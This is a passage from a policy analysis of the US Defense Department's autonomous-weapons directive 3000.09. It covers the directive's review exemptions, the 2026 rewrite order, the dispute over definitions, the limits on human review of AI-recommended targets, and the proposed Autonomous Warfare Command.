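The revision also changed which senior officials must approve a weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who replaces the chairman, take part in the reviews before development and before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. An approved weapon must go back to them if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures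 change substantially. The directive does not define "substantially", so a programme that updates its recognition software every few weeks has a good deal of room to decide whether an update requires another review.

### A robot, a ship gun and the 2014 boats

The procedure is easier to judge when applied to actual designs. These results follow from the wording of the two versions and are not decisions by the Pentagon:

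| Weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dahlgren's robot, patrolling and shooting at weapons without approval | Senior review | Senior review |
| The same robot, under supervision and shooting only at equipment that attacks it | Senior review | Excused |
| An automatic gun like Phalanx on a crewed ship | Excused | Excused |
| The same gun defending an uncrewed boat | Senior review | Excused if supervised |
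| The 2014 boats, with a sailor selecting each target | Excused | Excused |
| The 2014 boats, with software selecting attackers near a crewed ship | Senior review | Probably excused if supervised |

The Dahlgren robot is autonomous because it selects its own targets. It falls outside every exemption in the 2012 text because it is not confined to defending a crewed ship or base and its bullets are kinetic. The 2023 version explicitly requires approval for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so the robot would still need review even if Canning's dial were turned to remote control when people appear.

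The drafters plainly had the ship gun in mind. It protects a crew against an attack that leaves no time to ask for permission to fire, and the crew can switch it off. The directive defines supervision as the ability to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". For a gun with seven seconds to hit a missile, that might mean stopping the second burst but not the first. Whether this is real supervision depends on what else is in the line of fire. The Missouri was in the line of fire when the Jarrett's gun shot at the Missouri's chaff.

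Nobody fielded armed boats on the James River in 2014, so the exercise did not need senior approval. Navy policy was that a sailor would initiate any fire, so a later armed version would also have counted as semi-autonomous if the sailor selected the particular vessel to fire on. If the software selected it, the 2012 directive would have required a review, because the boats' guns would not have been aboard the ship they protected. The 2023 directive accepts networked defence, in which the guns can be on other vessels, so the same boats could probably avoid the review if an operator supervised them and the attack was sudden or massed.

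That last change received too little attention. An approaching speedboat counts as equipment, even though three people may be aboard. Like Canning's rule, the exemption restricts what the weapon aims at but does little to protect people inside the target. The supervisor might also have little evidence for overruling the software, as in the 2016 trials.

### How far the directive mirrors Dahlgren's approach

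Canning was right that the directive separates equipment from people. A supervised defensive weapon may not select people as targets without senior approval, and the exemption for non-lethal force covers only its use against equipment. Both documents also let a person take responsibility for selecting a target while software does much of the rest.

But Dahlgren wanted robots that would destroy weapons with guns and missiles, on patrol as well as in defence. The directive's exemption for fully autonomous action against equipment covers only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. A robot may jam a missile launcher's radar without senior review, but it needs that review to shoot at the launcher unprovoked, which is what Canning's concept was meant to make acceptable.

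The two also differ on attacks against people. Canning's rule reserves them for a human operator, while under the directive a machine might carry them out alone after senior review. The directive is therefore stricter than Canning's rule about guns aimed at equipment but more permissive about weapons aimed at people.

The directive does not closely mirror Canning's concept. Its exemptions for lethal weapons cover only those that defend something against attack, and the Dahlgren rule has no such limit. Canning could fairly reply that his robot might well pass a review, since a design that warns people, records its attacks and aims only at equipment would probably make a better case to the reviewers than one without those features.

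The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles brought the directive closer to Dahlgren's idea. Canning had wanted robots to shoot back at the source of incoming fire, and under the 2023 text a supervised robot may do this without senior review if it aims at equipment. The directive leaves unclear whether a rifle that someone is holding counts as equipment. Treating it as equipment would rely on the same distinction that journalists ridiculed in 2007.

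### Whether the standard is too vague

Critics object most to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed an opportunity to clear up the original's ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association noted that the new version again did not clarify the wording. A programme could describe its level of judgment as appropriate whether a sailor studies every target for a minute or a commander draws a box on a chart and leaves for six hours.

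Secrecy makes the vagueness of "appropriate" worse. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. A vague standard can become clear over time if people can read the decisions made under it, as happens with much of the law. But only the reviewers and programme staff know how "appropriate" has been interpreted in these reviews.

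American officials have defended the flexible wording by saying that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. This is a reasonable argument, since a gun like Phalanx would be nearly useless under a rule strict enough for a robot watching a parked launcher, while a rule that suited Phalanx would let the robot fire at a launcher that an operator had hours to examine. Horowitz told NOTUS that the drafters of the current version meant it to adapt to new technologies. A fixed rule requiring a human in the loop or a button press could soon be out of date.

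This is a convincing case against one rule for all weapons, but the department could write different rules for different kinds of weapon. Its exemptions already do this by specifying the purpose, the type of target and the need for supervision. It could add, for example, that a robot with time to warn its target must also request its operator's approval whenever the communications link works, or that an operator must see the sensor picture before approving a shot.

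Stumborg and colleagues offered another way to make the standard usable. They thought subjective, poorly defined terms made the Pentagon's principles hard to put into practice. They collected 565 possible sources of risk from documents on both sides of the debate and wrote each as a question. A buyer could turn the questions into requirements for the builder, or a commander could use them as a checklist before a mission. People may answer such a long list without thinking, but a tester can at least check the answer to a specific question.

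### The order to rewrite the directive in 2026

The January 2023 text was still the latest update in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. Small Wars Journal summarised the purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This covers whose orders a weapon follows but leaves open how much a person should know or decide before it fires.

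Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later about the dangers of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body that had replaced the Replicator programme, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, reported that Gallego also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of AI-recommended targets.

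It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. On 14 October, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn discussed the directive's terms in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* and linked to the directive without mentioning a new version, but this is only weak evidence that none existed. The directive does not require the department to announce waivers, so it is also not publicly known whether the deputy secretary has waived the senior review for any weapon.

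### The dispute over what the directive should cover

Much of the argument that summer was about definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that people apply the directive to the drone or missile that delivers force, while the important decisions are moving to software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. Bondar and Mande would extend the definition to any software "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

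In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (24 July 2026), Tan proposes a narrower remedy, which is to tighten the existing definitions but keep their structure. One problem is that forces field some weapons that can select their own targets as semi-autonomous, purely because policy tells operators to choose the targets. The directive forbids commanders from using such a weapon autonomously without the required approval, but a change of orders could remove the human decision without any change to the machine. A technical lock that operators could not bypass would be stronger protection than the label.

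Horowitz and Kahn prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is, because autonomy depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. They consider software that recommends targets to be part of planning rather than a weapon, because people review its recommendations and pass the chosen targets to operators, who then use weapons with varying degrees of autonomy.

That distinction works as long as people actually review the targets. NOTUS cites reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Ten people sharing the checking around the clock would each have had about 14 minutes per target, while a single reviewer would have had only those 86 seconds. The reports do not establish how many people checked the targets or how long they took.

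American forces also hit a girls' school in Iran by mistake early in the war, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. A senior review of the weapon would probably not have prevented this, since a missile can hit the building people selected and still kill the wrong people. Bondar and Mande are right that rules that cover only the weapon miss this kind of error. Their definition might not cover this error either if a person approved the target, because the software would then not have acted without human intervention.

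*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The Senate's draft would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported, but it does not define that judgment. The draft would therefore write the existing ambiguity into law, though it would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

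The definitions had already contributed to a dispute with Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, which rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Horowitz and Kahn attribute the break partly to the difference between the company's term, "fully autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's, "autonomous weapon systems". The Pentagon's term covers a ship gun supervised by a crew, which few people would call fully autonomous.

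### The new manager and the proposed command

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported at the start of July that, while the rewrite was pending, Hegseth had also ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. The new post does not in itself change who must approve an autonomous weapon or what level of human judgment is appropriate.

On 30 September Hegseth made a much larger proposal, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

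The memo describes the mission as building cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Neither the mission statement nor the deadlines Vincent reports mention human judgment. A one-page memo about setting up an organisation would not normally repeat the department's weapons rules, so the omission is not evidence that the command would loosen the standard.

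A new unified combatant command needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The 2023 directive already applies to all combatant commands, so it would require the new one to get the same approvals as any other. The new command's planners also want "service-like authorities", which could include buying weapons. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons, so a command that bought its own would have to be added to that list.
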